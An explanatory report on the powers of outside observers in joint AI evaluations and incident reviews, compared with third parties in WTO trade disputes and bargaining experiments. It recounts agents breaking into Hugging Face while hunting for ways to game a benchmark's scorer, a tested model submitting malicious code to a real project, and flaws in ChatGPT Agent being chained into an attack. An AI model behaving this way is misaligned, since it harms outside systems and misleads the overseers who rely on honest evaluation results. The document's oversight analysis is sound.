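# Non-party observers in joint AI evaluations and incident reviews

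## What a non-party observer is

A non-party observer is a person or organisation that the participants admit to a joint test of AI systems or an inquiry into an AI incident. The observer's own systems and conduct are not under examination, and it has no vote on the outcome. The practical question is who should be admitted besides the companies or governments directly concerned, and what powers they should have.

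Two cases show how far the answers can differ. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, tested each other's public models and published the results in separate posts, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Readers had to rely on the two competitors' reports. A year later OpenAI let three outside researchers study how its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable, or "frontier", models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their account, which appeared in August 2026 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

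### Parties, observers and other roles

A party is an organisation whose system, conduct or legal position is at issue in a test, review or dispute. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face were both parties because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. An organisation that is a party in one proceeding may not be one in the next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Hugging Face among the organisations with which Anthropic was in early talks about evaluation. Hugging Face would not be a party in that work.

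A non-party can take one of four roles. An observer attends but does not decide the outcome. An outside investigator goes further, gathering evidence and reaching findings. A mediator helps the parties agree, carrying proposals between them and perhaps suggesting wording, but leaves the decision to them. An adjudicator, such as a judge or an arbitrator, hears the parties and issues a binding decision.

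Investigators and adjudicators are easy to confuse because both reach conclusions. An investigator concludes what happened and why, and the parties may reject that conclusion. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI wrote its own report, which drew partly on the outsiders' work, and METR did not see that report before publication. Nobody in the process had authority to reconcile the two accounts.

Writers on AI safety use a different vocabulary, which classifies the work but mostly does not define the standing of the people doing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations operating them, "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technologies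 and claims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Someone who does this from outside the company is an outside investigator, regardless of their title in the contract.

### Five powers

Job titles in this field are a poor guide to what a person may do. An outsider's role is better described by which of five powers they hold: to be present, to see evidence, to speak, to decide findings and to publish.

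Presence means attending test runs or meetings, or working where the records are kept. It does not guarantee seeing evidence, since a visitor may attend a meeting where nobody opens a log file. A reviewer can also receive a full set of documents without visiting.

Observers can have different degrees of access to evidence, and two companies that both promise "access" can mean very different things by it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With "black-box" model access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access includes full internals and the ability to retrain the model. Information may cover training data, internal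 test results and details of safeguards. Time matters as much as the other two. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Speaking means asking questions, talking to staff, objecting during the work or commenting on a draft. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Much of what an outsider learns depends on being able to speak, since writers rarely explain in a document why they left something out.

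Deciding findings means settling what the resulting account will state as established. This is narrower than deciding the outcome, since an evaluator may find a model dangerous while the company remains free to release it. The power to publish is also separate. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an evaluator on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access reaches conclusions but needs the company's approval to publish them.

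The table places four typical roles on the five powers.

| Role | Be present | See evidence | Speak | Decide findings | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent observer | Yes, at agreed sessions | Only what the parties show in the session | No | No | Usually no |
| Commenting observer | Yes, or by reviewing drafts | What the parties choose to share, sometimes in confidence | Yes: questions and comments | No; the parties may ignore the comments | Sometimes, its own comments |
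| Embedded evaluator | Yes, for weeks or months | Some of what staff can see, with agreed exclusions | Yes, with staff, under agreed rules | Its own findings; the company still decides what to do | Usually, subject to redaction; sometimes only with approval |
| Outside investigator | Usually, for part of the inquiry | Records within the scope, and more on request | Yes, including interviews | Yes, on what happened and why | Usually, subject to redaction |

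An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company for weeks or months with some of the access staff have. METR has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and a team of six is embedded at OpenAI under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Some arrangements do not fit a single row. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports resemble a commenting observer's work because Anthropic wrote the reports and chose their conclusions, but METR also saw unredacted text and published a judgement under its own name.

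Most "independent evaluators" in AI have more powers than an observer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, lists three functions for outside assessors: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. All three require the outsider to do technical work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Someone with only an observer's powers could not have done this investigative work.

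Observers in the strict sense are more familiar from trade disputes, accident investigation and arms inspection than from AI. This report covers both observers and outside investigators, together called "outsiders", because the same questions about access and candour arise for each.

### Hard cases

An evaluator whose own test causes an incident is no longer an outside investigator. It becomes a party to the review, as the model's developer already is, because its choices also need explaining, such as what network access it left open and which safeguards it switched off. A test caused such an incident in July 2026, when a model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute submitted malicious code to a real software project. The evaluator will probably be the best witness, but it cannot also serve as the review's outsider.

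The maker of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can also become a party, depending on what the review covers. METR found that the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. These tasks, from the benchmark ExploitGym, required them to exploit a software flaw in a way that nobody could. ExploitGym's developers had not intended the tasks to be impossible. If a review covers only how the agents reached Hugging Face, the developers are at most witnesses, but they are a party to the question of why the agents were given impossible tasks, because it concerns their work.

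A rival company can be a non-party observer without being neutral. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI were both parties because each had its own models under test. A third developer sitting in would have been a non-party observer, but it would have had good reason to study its competitors' methods and to welcome a bad result. A rival stops being a non-party if the exercise comes to cover its own systems or leads to a rule that it will have to follow. Until then, the parties have good grounds for showing it less evidence than they would show a university researcher.

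A competitor can also be present by owning an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation, because it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar control by one. Developers also fear that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to the next. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, described talks about stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another idea in those talks was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Those employees would be observing on behalf of a party, so they would not be non-party observers.

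The last case is an outsider paid by one of the parties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Payment alone does not make Accenture a party, since its own systems and conduct are not at issue. The classification depends on who controls the findings. If the paying company can change the conclusions, the outsider is that company's adviser. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes both kinds of help. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and separately worked with METR and Redwood, which were to publish their own findings.

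An evaluator that refuses a fee can still be under pressure. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Bak-Coleman's more general complaint is that AEF-1 cannot deal with developers using future access to influence evaluators, since an evaluator who wants to return has a reason to be lenient. METR's investigators acknowledged something close to this. They wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose several protections, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. These would do more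 to reduce financial and career pressures than the pressure to be invited back.

### How the work proceeds

A joint evaluation begins with an agreement on which models to test, who will choose the tests, and which safeguards to relax. In the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI, each company ran its own tests on the other's models, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered. The tests looked for problems such as flattery of the user, self-preservation, and willingness to help with misuse. Each company published its own findings. Anthropic reported some concerning behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, and OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well when its testers tried to persuade them to bypass their safeguards. The two companies would have had to settle any disagreement over a test's fairness themselves.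 An outside observer could have attended the test runs or compared the draft findings with the raw results.

Outsiders can also run the whole exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working toward an answer.

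An incident review usually starts inside the company that ran the system. Its staff discover the event, preserve the logs and begin to reconstruct what happened. If the company admits outsiders, it agrees with them on the questions, dates, systems and records they may examine. The outsiders read the evidence, question staff, perhaps run experiments, and write a draft, which the company checks for errors and secrets before publication. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to do this routinely, logging such events systematically and investigating the most serious ones in depth. In practice, the steps rarely follow this order neatly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own inquiry was still running while the outsiders worked, so both groups were revising their understanding at the same time.

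### Where parties and outsiders disagree

Disagreements in both kinds of work fall under six headings.

- Scope. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and its own investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope. The outsiders could therefore report on what the agents did, but had no mandate to judge the company's response.
- Access. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the magazine objected that under OpenAI's later scheme the company could in many cases approve each member of the outside teams and choose which staff they spoke to.
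- Method. METR (2026), reviewing the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also recommended a larger sample and finer response options for the staff surveys on which Anthropic had relied.
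- Cause. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early account that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The choice between these explanations affects what a developer should fix.
- Redaction, the removal of text from an outsider's report at a party's request. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning; OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. In a March 2026 review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions by their scope and by whether the stated reasons were convincing, among other criteria.
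- Publication. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, in the story carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Disagreements over redaction and access are hard to resolve by goodwill alone, because a detail that an evaluator needs to judge the risk may be one that the company regards as a trade secret.

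### Settled, escalated and stable

A disagreement is settled when both sides accept something that ends it, such as more data, a corrected text or agreed wording. For example, METR's investigators complained in a draft that their set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a fuller one. The two sides can still settle on an answer that is wrong or vague.

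A disagreement has escalated when it moves to a more public, formal or hostile forum, such as the press, a regulator or a court. The quarrel over publication rights escalated when people familiar with private negotiations described it to Reuters. An outsider with no power to publish may have no other way to get an answer, so escalation is not in itself a sign that the outsider did harm. Some disagreements neither settle nor escalate, and the parties carry on after the outsider records an objection.

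An arrangement is stable if the parties use it again after it has produced an unwelcome finding, on terms no worse for the outsider. Repetition alone proves little, since a company may renew a reviewer who never objects. A second invitation does not count if it comes with a narrower scope or a new right of veto.

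## Third parties and settlement in trade disputes

Few AI reviews have admitted outsiders so far, so nobody can yet measure how their presence affects the chance of agreement. Trade disputes offer far more cases. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade agreements among more than 160 members, has a formal procedure for complaints that a member has broken the rules. *Silence is Golden?* (Konken, 2018) counts 566 such complaints between the WTO's founding in 1995 and August 2018. Other members can ask to sit in on a dispute, and the records list who did so and how each dispute ended.

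The WTO calls a government that joins in this way a third party. It is a non-party observer but is rarely neutral, because most third parties sell the same goods as the complainant or care about the precedent a ruling will set.

### How a dispute proceeds

*Too Close to Settle?*, a master's thesis (Hafizh, 2025), describes the steps of a WTO dispute. A dispute begins when one government, the complainant, formally asks another, the defendant, for private negotiations called consultations. If the two sides have not agreed after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, typically three independent trade experts. The panel reads written arguments, holds two meetings with both sides, sends them a draft for comment, and then rules on whether the defendant has broken a WTO agreement. The ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. A defendant that loses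 must change its measure within a reasonable period. If it does not, the complainant can seek compensation or permission to retaliate.

Either side can appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body, but it stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because it had too few members. *Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) examines how governments have worked around the impasse. The settlement studies below all cover disputes from 2016 or earlier, when both sides could still expect a final ruling if their talks failed.

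About 63% of WTO disputes never reach a panel ruling, according to *Fear of Crowds in WTO Disputes* (Johns and Pelc, 2013). In about half of these, the two sides notify the WTO of an agreed solution, and in the rest the complainant drops the case. Settling early saves both governments the cost of litigation and spares the defendant a public finding against it.

The complainant partly determines how many governments attend the consultations. It can file under either of two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the WTO inherited. Article XXII covers measures that affect the complainant's trade, whether or not they break a rule. Article XXIII covers broken obligations and lost benefits. Many complaints fit either article, but the two have different rules on which governments may attend.

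| Stage | Who may join | What a third party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations under Article XXII | Members that declare an interest within 10 days, unless the defendant objects | Attend the private talks and give its views |
| Consultations under Article XXIII | Nobody has a right to join | Wait for the panel stage |
| Panel | Any member with a substantial interest, whether or not the two sides agree | Read the first written arguments, file its own, and speak at a dedicated session |
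| Appeal | Third parties from the panel stage | Present views on the legal questions |

Defendants almost never use their power to object to another country joining the early talks, because a country they turn away can file its own complaint, which would burden them far more than one extra delegation. The complainant's choice of article therefore largely determines whether those talks are open or closed.

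### Fewer early settlements

Most research before 2006 asked whether third parties influence rulings. Busch and Reinhardt (2006), in *Three's a Crowd*, studied what happens before a ruling and found that third-party participation made early settlement less likely in disputes filed up to 2002. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, report the size of the effect Busch and Reinhardt found. The odds of settlement fell by more than half on average, and an agreed solution became almost impossible with as few as five third parties. In their own analysis of disputes between 1995 and 2011, Kucik and Pelc also found that third parties made settlement less likely.

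Halving the odds of settlement lowers its probability by less than half. Suppose that 60 of every 100 disputes would settle without third parties, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Halving the odds to 0.75 means that about 43 of every 100 would settle. That is still a large drop for a change that requires almost nothing of the newcomers.

Busch and Reinhardt's explanation is that an audience makes both sides want to look tough. A defendant that concedes in front of five other governments shows all of them how much pressure it takes to make it concede. Trade records cannot isolate this motive, but laboratory experiments on observed negotiators can test it more directly.

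By making settlement less likely, third parties also change which disputes reach a panel, and this makes their influence on rulings hard to measure. In the example above, 40 disputes go to a ruling without third parties and 57 go with them. The additional 17 would otherwise have settled, and their legal merits may differ from those of the other 40. If so, the complainants' success rate would change even if panels ignored the third parties' submissions. This is a selection effect, because researchers can observe rulings only in disputes that did not settle. After adjusting for it, Busch and Reinhardt still found evidence that third-party support raised a complainant's chance of a legal victory.

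Another difficulty is that countries choose which disputes to join. A policy that hurts many exporters will attract many third parties, and it may be harder for the defendant to abandon. The policy itself could therefore explain part of the link between large numbers of third parties and failed talks.

Johns and Pelc studied how countries decide whether to join a dispute as third parties. The average dispute in their data had just under four third parties, but would have had more than 14 if every country with a comparable trade interest had joined. Joining costs very little, so expense cannot explain the gap. In their model, third parties can share in the private benefits of a settlement, but each additional one makes settlement less likely. A country therefore has less reason to join when it sees many others joining.

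To test this, they had to separate a country's reaction to the number of other third parties from whatever drew those third parties to the dispute. They predicted that number from the rest of the world's trade stake in the dispute and found that a higher predicted number made each remaining country less likely to join. The result supports Busch and Reinhardt indirectly, since governments that stay away from crowded disputes behave as if more third parties make settlement harder.

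The private benefits of a settlement can be large. When Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a Brazilian cotton fund instead of removing them, and Brazil suspended its case. Several poorer cotton producers had joined as third parties. In late 2012, Brazil announced that it would use the fund to help developing countries, and Paraguay, one of the third parties, was expected to be the first new recipient.

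Countries that are not parties to a dispute can gain more from a ruling than from a settlement. When the United States won a case against Japan's restrictions on imported apples, New Zealand's growers also benefited because Japan had to relax its rules for everyone. New Zealand shipped barely any apples to Japan in 2005, the year the dispute ended, and almost 22 tonnes in 2008.

### Third parties as insurance

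Complainants often file under the more open article rather than Article XXIII, which would keep third parties out. This is surprising if third parties make agreement harder and the complainant wants a deal. *Who Gets to Be In the Room?* (Johns and Pelc, 2014) explains the choice with a model in which third parties work as a kind of insurance.

The complainant picks an article at the outset, when it has some idea of how strong its case is but does not know how the dispute will end. Third parties add voices and issues to the dispute, which in the model reduces both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing.

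Whether a complainant would want such a bargain depends on its chance of winning, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a complainant gains 100 from a win and loses 40 from a defeat without third parties, but gains 80 or loses 10 with them. If its chance of winning is 30%, a ruling is worth 2 on average without third parties and 17 with them. At 80%, the figures are 72 and 62, and at 60% the two options are equal. A complainant with a weak case therefore prefers to have third parties present and files under Article XXII, while one with a strong case has less need for protection against defeat and files under Article XXIII.

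A complainant with a weak case can also expect less from a panel, so it is more willing to accept a modest offer. In an Article XXII case, this willingness works against the effect of third parties, who make a deal harder to reach.

Johns and Pelc tested the model on disputes from 1995 to 2011. Article XXII cases were more likely to settle than Article XXIII cases with the same number of third parties. Complainants that filed under Article XXIII were more likely to win a ruling, and defendants were less likely to appeal it, as one would expect if stronger cases are filed there. Filing under Article XXII, the open article, did not hinder settlement, because the complainants that chose it were the most willing to settle.

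In the model, third parties still reduce the chance of a deal. The comparison holds their number fixed, so it leaves out any harm done by the additional countries that an open filing attracts. A high settlement rate in open proceedings may reflect who chose to open them.

### Why they join

*How Do the Third Parties Contribute to WTO Dispute Resolution?* (2022), a *Journal of World Trade* article on all disputes from 1995 to 2012, separates third parties by motive. Some countries with almost no trade at stake join by claiming a "systemic interest", meaning that they care how the panel interprets the rules because the interpretation may affect later disputes. According to the article, these countries gave panels better information than other third parties did, helped to speed up disputes, and made defendants more likely to comply with rulings. The quality of the information matters because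 WTO panels cannot investigate members and rely mainly on what governments submit.

This finding can be true alongside Busch and Reinhardt's, although the article presents it as a challenge to the view of third parties as spoilers. Busch and Reinhardt asked whether a dispute ended before a ruling. A dispute that reaches a ruling can still finish quickly, and good briefs would help it do so. Countries may also claim a systemic interest most often in disputes about a clear legal question, which panels could resolve faster anyway. The firmer conclusion is that an outsider who wants a sound interpretation has a different effect from one who wants a share of the deal.

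Konken found that 22% of third parties in disputes with a final ruling made no oral or written statement to the panel. Some may have been satisfied with another country's arguments, and others may have feared offending a larger trading partner. Konken's evidence points mainly to limited capacity at home, since a delegation in Geneva needs its government's approval to speak and some governments could not prepare a position in time. Among countries with a systemic interest, the predicted chance of speaking was 58% for those with the least effective bureaucracies and 92% for those with the most effective.

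Third parties' ties to the disputants also seem to matter. Hafizh examined 516 disputes from 1995 to 2016 and measured both the number of trade agreements linking third parties to the disputants and the depth of those agreements, meaning how much they commit their members to. With the number of third parties held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of agreements was associated with a 5-point fall in the probability of early settlement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in depth with a 12-point fall. The volume of trade between third parties and disputants had no clear effect.

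Hafizh's explanation is that a government bargains more cautiously in front of partners with whom it has many other commitments, because a concession may damage its reputation with them. The thesis shows only a correlation, and close treaty partners may join disputes that are already more difficult. Still, it suggests that two outsiders of equal size and wealth can affect the same negotiation differently.

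### What private deals cost others

A higher rate of settlement is good only if the settlements are fair to members that took no part in them. The WTO's "most-favoured-nation" rule requires a member that lowers a trade barrier for one country to lower it for all. The rule also applies to settlements, but other members can hardly enforce it when they do not know the terms. One notice, of an early settlement between Hungary and Croatia, was a single sentence saying that they had found a satisfactory solution.

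Both sides have a motive to exploit this. The complainant wants access to the defendant's market, and the defendant wants to open that market as little as possible, so a concession that only the complainant can use suits both. Under an earlier agreement on beef, Japan created a special category for a kind that only the United States exported, and liberalised imports of that kind alone. In a later dispute over seaweed, Japan reserved an import quota for South Korea.

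Kucik and Pelc looked for such deals in trade figures. For 242 disputes over goods, they compared the defendant's imports from the complainant with its imports from other members during the five years after each dispute ended. They controlled for earlier trade in the same goods, so that a complainant would not appear to have gained merely because it already sold more.

After early settlements, defendants imported about $750,000 a year of the disputed goods from the average complainant and $484,000 from the average non-participant. That is 55% more, although the article's text gives the gap as 68%. The estimate for complainants is imprecise, with a likely range of roughly $535,000 to $1.06 million. After panel rulings, complainants had no measurable advantage. The advantage after early settlements remained when Kucik and Pelc left out cases brought by the United States and the European Union,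 so it did not come from power alone.

Disputes that settle differ from those that go to a ruling, so privacy alone may not explain the contrast between the two groups. But the figures may understate the problem, because they cover only the goods in dispute and not any favour granted elsewhere.

Kucik and Pelc found that the gains from early settlements spread more evenly across the membership when third parties attended, even after allowing for third parties making settlement less likely. Third parties may attend to protect their own interests. A Japanese trade official told the researchers that one of Japan's main reasons for joining was to make sure that the two sides did not favour each other at its expense. A third party that protects itself in this way also makes it harder to hide a discriminatory deal from everyone else.

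Kucik and Pelc blame the secrecy of the outcome rather than that of the talks, and they point to antitrust law as a model for overseeing settlements. This distinction is useful beyond trade because two sides can bargain in private and still be required to show someone what they agreed.

### An illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how one third party can both reduce the chance of a deal and make the deal fairer.

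Suppose a complainant has a claim worth 100 and a 60% chance of winning, and litigation would cost each side 10. The complainant can expect 50 from a ruling, which is 60 minus its costs, so it will accept no less to settle. The defendant can expect to lose 70, which is 60 plus its costs, so it will offer no more. Any settlement between 50 and 70 leaves both sides at least as well off as the expected result of a ruling.

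Now suppose that a third party attends the talks and that the defendant must give it half of whatever it gives the complainant, but only if the case settles. The defendant then gives up 1.5 for each 1 it concedes to the complainant, so the most it can offer the complainant is 70 divided by 1.5, or 46.7. The complainant still wants 50, so no deal is possible.

If a ruling spreads in the same way, a defeated defendant would lose 150 instead of 100, so its expected loss is 90 plus 10, or 100. Dividing by 1.5 gives a maximum offer of 66.7, so the settlement range is 50 to 66.7.

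| Who must receive a share | Least the complainant accepts | Most the defendant offers | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| The third party, only after a settlement | 50 | 46.7 | None |
| The third party, after a settlement or a ruling | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| The third party, only after a ruling | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The last row is closest to closed consultations at the WTO. A ruling would oblige the defendant to open its market to others, while a private settlement might not. The defendant would therefore concede up to the full value of the claim to avoid a ruling, and the complainant could gain a lot at the third party's expense. Admitting the third party to the talks moves the dispute to the row above. The room for a deal shrinks from 50 to 16.7, which fits Busch and Reinhardt's finding. The third party also receives its share, which fits Kucik and Pelc's.

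A narrower range also leaves less room for the two sides to disagree about the chance of winning. Their estimates can differ by up to 20 percentage points and still allow a deal when nobody else receives a share, but by only about 17 points when the third party shares in both outcomes.

The second row shows why a third party might hold back. If it insists on half, there is no settlement, so it gets nothing. Asking for 40% or less would leave some room for a deal, since 70 divided by 1.4 is 50. It could also stay away, as many governments do.

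The calculation leaves out reputation, which can prevent a settlement even when the third party takes no share. If the defendant expects to lose 25 in later disputes for having looked weak in front of the third party, the most it would offer falls from 70 to 45, and again there is no deal.

### What carries over to AI reviews

The closest parallel in AI evaluations is an observer that gains from the outcome. Suppose two developers are testing each other's models while a third watches. One offers to share its raw test logs to settle a disagreement over a score. If the observer can then ask for the same logs, the developer would be giving up more than it meant to and may withdraw the offer. An observer with no claim on what the parties concede, such as a research group interested in sound methods, is closer to a country with a systemic interest. The parties could bring a rival closer to that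 position by agreeing in advance that attending gives it no right to anything they exchange.

Private settlement poses a similar risk in both fields. Two companies in a joint evaluation might each agree to leave out a result that embarrasses the other. Both would be satisfied, but customers and the public would be worse off. Kucik and Pelc's distinction suggests a compromise in which the companies argue over the draft privately and an outsider then compares the agreed text with the underlying results.

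Selection effects also occur in AI incident reviews, although they may run in a different direction. At the WTO the complainant decides how open the early talks will be, whereas in an AI incident review the developer whose system caused the incident usually decides, and its position is closer to a defendant's. A developer might invite outsiders because it expects a favourable report, or because it has lost so much trust that nobody would believe its own. Without knowing which motive is more common, researchers can learn little about the effect of outsiders by comparing reviews with and without them.

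The size of the WTO effects does not apply to joint AI evaluations and incident reviews. Third parties in WTO disputes are governments that meet in one dispute after another, and a treaty entitles them to the same tariff cuts as the complainant. No such rule obliges an AI company to give every observer what it gives one party. Each additional country that receives a tariff cut also exposes domestic producers to more competition, whereas the burden of correcting a sentence in a report does not grow with the number of readers. Trade secrets are an exception, since each additional reader adds to the risk of a leak.

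The largest difference is that most AI reviews have no adjudicator to issue a ruling if talks fail. WTO members decide whether to settle with an expected verdict in mind, and the range in the illustration exists only because both sides can estimate that verdict. The comparison is closer when a lawsuit is likely. Otherwise, a company that rejects a compromise risks a critical public report, and the strength of that threat depends on whether the outsider is free to publish.

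## What experiments and ceasefires show about being watched

Governments choose which trade disputes to join, but in a laboratory, researchers can give many people the same bargaining problem and have an audience watch only some of them. Ceasefires provide evidence about a later stage, when both sides have signed an agreement and each must decide whether to trust the other.

An outside observer can change a dispute in three ways. Negotiators may posture, taking a harder line than they would in private because of how it looks to the people watching, which makes deadlock more likely. The observer may also supply facts that both sides trust, which makes settlement more likely when the two sides disagree because they know different things. Lastly, the observer may make a broken promise visible. Each side can then sign with less fear that the other will cheat, but an exposed breach can escalate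 the dispute if the injured side feels it has to respond in public.

### Negotiators in front of their own side

From 1979 onwards, the psychologists Peter Carnevale and Dean Pruitt and their colleagues studied negotiators who could be watched by the people they represented. *From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, 2020) reviews these experiments. In one from 1981, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, and the researchers varied whether teammates could see the talks. Negotiators who were watched made more threats, argued more and tried harder to raise their own status. They cooperated less even when their teammates did not hold them accountable for the settlement.

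Men and women responded differently to surveillance. Men used tougher tactics under it, while without it women were tougher than men. Perhaps an audience pushes people towards the behaviour they think it expects, tough or not.

Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, combined the results of more than 70 published bargaining experiments to compare the size of such effects. Most of the experiments were laboratory simulations lasting no more than two hours. Druckman expressed each result as a correlation between the experimental condition and how far negotiators gave way, where 0 means no effect and 1 would mean that the condition alone determined the outcome.

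| What the experimenters varied | Average effect on yielding |
|---|---|
| Preparing a strategy, rather than studying the issues | .39 |
| Competitive rather than cooperative outlook | .39 |
| Audience rather than privacy | .28 |
| Bargaining for a group rather than oneself | .24 |
| Large rather than small issues | .13 |

The correlation of .28 for audiences comes from five studies, whose results ranged from .18 to .39. The 1981 experiment and a 1986 one by Pruitt, Carnevale and colleagues fall in the middle of that range. A correlation of .28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in yielding. If half of all negotiators made a substantial concession, roughly 64% of those in private would do so, compared with 36% of those with an audience.

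The difference is noticeable, but Druckman classed it among the weaker effects. The journal version, Druckman (1994), added a ninth variable and again found stronger effects for outlook, preparation, time pressure and the distance between opening positions. This suggests that, for two companies about to compare test results, how each team prepares may matter more than who else is present.

Audiences also differed in how much pressure they created. In the experiment with the largest effect, participants had to describe embarrassing feelings to people who were evaluating them, and they were penalized for departing from their instructions. In the experiment with the smallest effect, participants defended a position they did not hold and had no material stake in their performance. An audience seems to harden negotiators most when backing down would humiliate them or leave them worse off.

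Druckman also compared these results with a simulated conference on industrial emissions, in which scientists and diplomats played the delegates. One version combined several conditions that discourage compromise, including heavy media coverage in the final stage, and another combined conditions that encourage it. The difference in yielding between the two versions was .59, compared with an average of .31 for experiments that varied one condition at a time. Participants rated the amount of media coverage as particularly important to their decisions in the later stages. A small effect in a two-hour experiment may therefore understate what happens when publicity, competition and a tough mandate coincide.

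### An audience with a stake

*Accountability and Coalitions* (van Deemen, van Thiel and Bouwman, 2017) reports a newer experiment in which each negotiator had a personal viewer who profited from the result. Three players divided points among themselves. A deal among all three was worth 80 points, a deal between two was worth 70, 60 or 40, depending on the pair, and a player left alone received nothing. No division of the 80 points was stable, because it would take 85 points to give every pair at least as much as it could get by leaving.

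The experiment involved 87 students at a Dutch university. Nine groups bargained without viewers. In the other ten, each viewer received a bonus equal to 30% of the negotiator's points. After two minutes of bargaining, the negotiators reported to their viewers, who could comment on their strategy. They then bargained for another three minutes. At the end of the round, a viewer could deduct two points for a poor performance.

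The deal included all three players in 48 of 54 rounds without viewers, but only 22 of 60 with them. Talks failed four times with viewers and never without them. Over six rounds, the average group earned 464 of a possible 480 points without viewers and 375 with them. Most of the loss came from pairs that shut out the third player, and a smaller part from failed talks. In a joint evaluation, the equivalent might be two companies agreeing on a text that a third participant refuses to sign.

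Because the same students played several rounds, the 114 outcomes are not independent, but the difference in total scores was still clear across the 19 groups. A more important limitation is that the viewers could advise and punish as well as watch, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. It is weak evidence about a neutral observer who gains nothing from a better score. The viewers' role was fairly similar to that of a company lawyer or press officer who sits behind the negotiators and steers them.

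### Why openness encourages posturing

*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) argues that scrutiny helps people hold officials accountable, but that open bargaining also encourages posturing. The public may not know whether an official is really defending its interests, and taking a tough position in public is an easy way to show loyalty. This argument bears on demands for transparency in international organisations, which often assume that negotiations between governments should face the same scrutiny as domestic ones.

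Suppose a negotiator can get a deal worth 50 for certain, or demand 70 with an even chance that the talks fail. Demanding 70 is worth 35 on average, so a negotiator who cares only about the result accepts 50. If constituents are watching and the negotiator values their approval of a firm stand at 20, demanding 70 becomes worth 55. The negotiator will then demand 70, and half of such talks will fail, although the constituents would have been better off with the deal.

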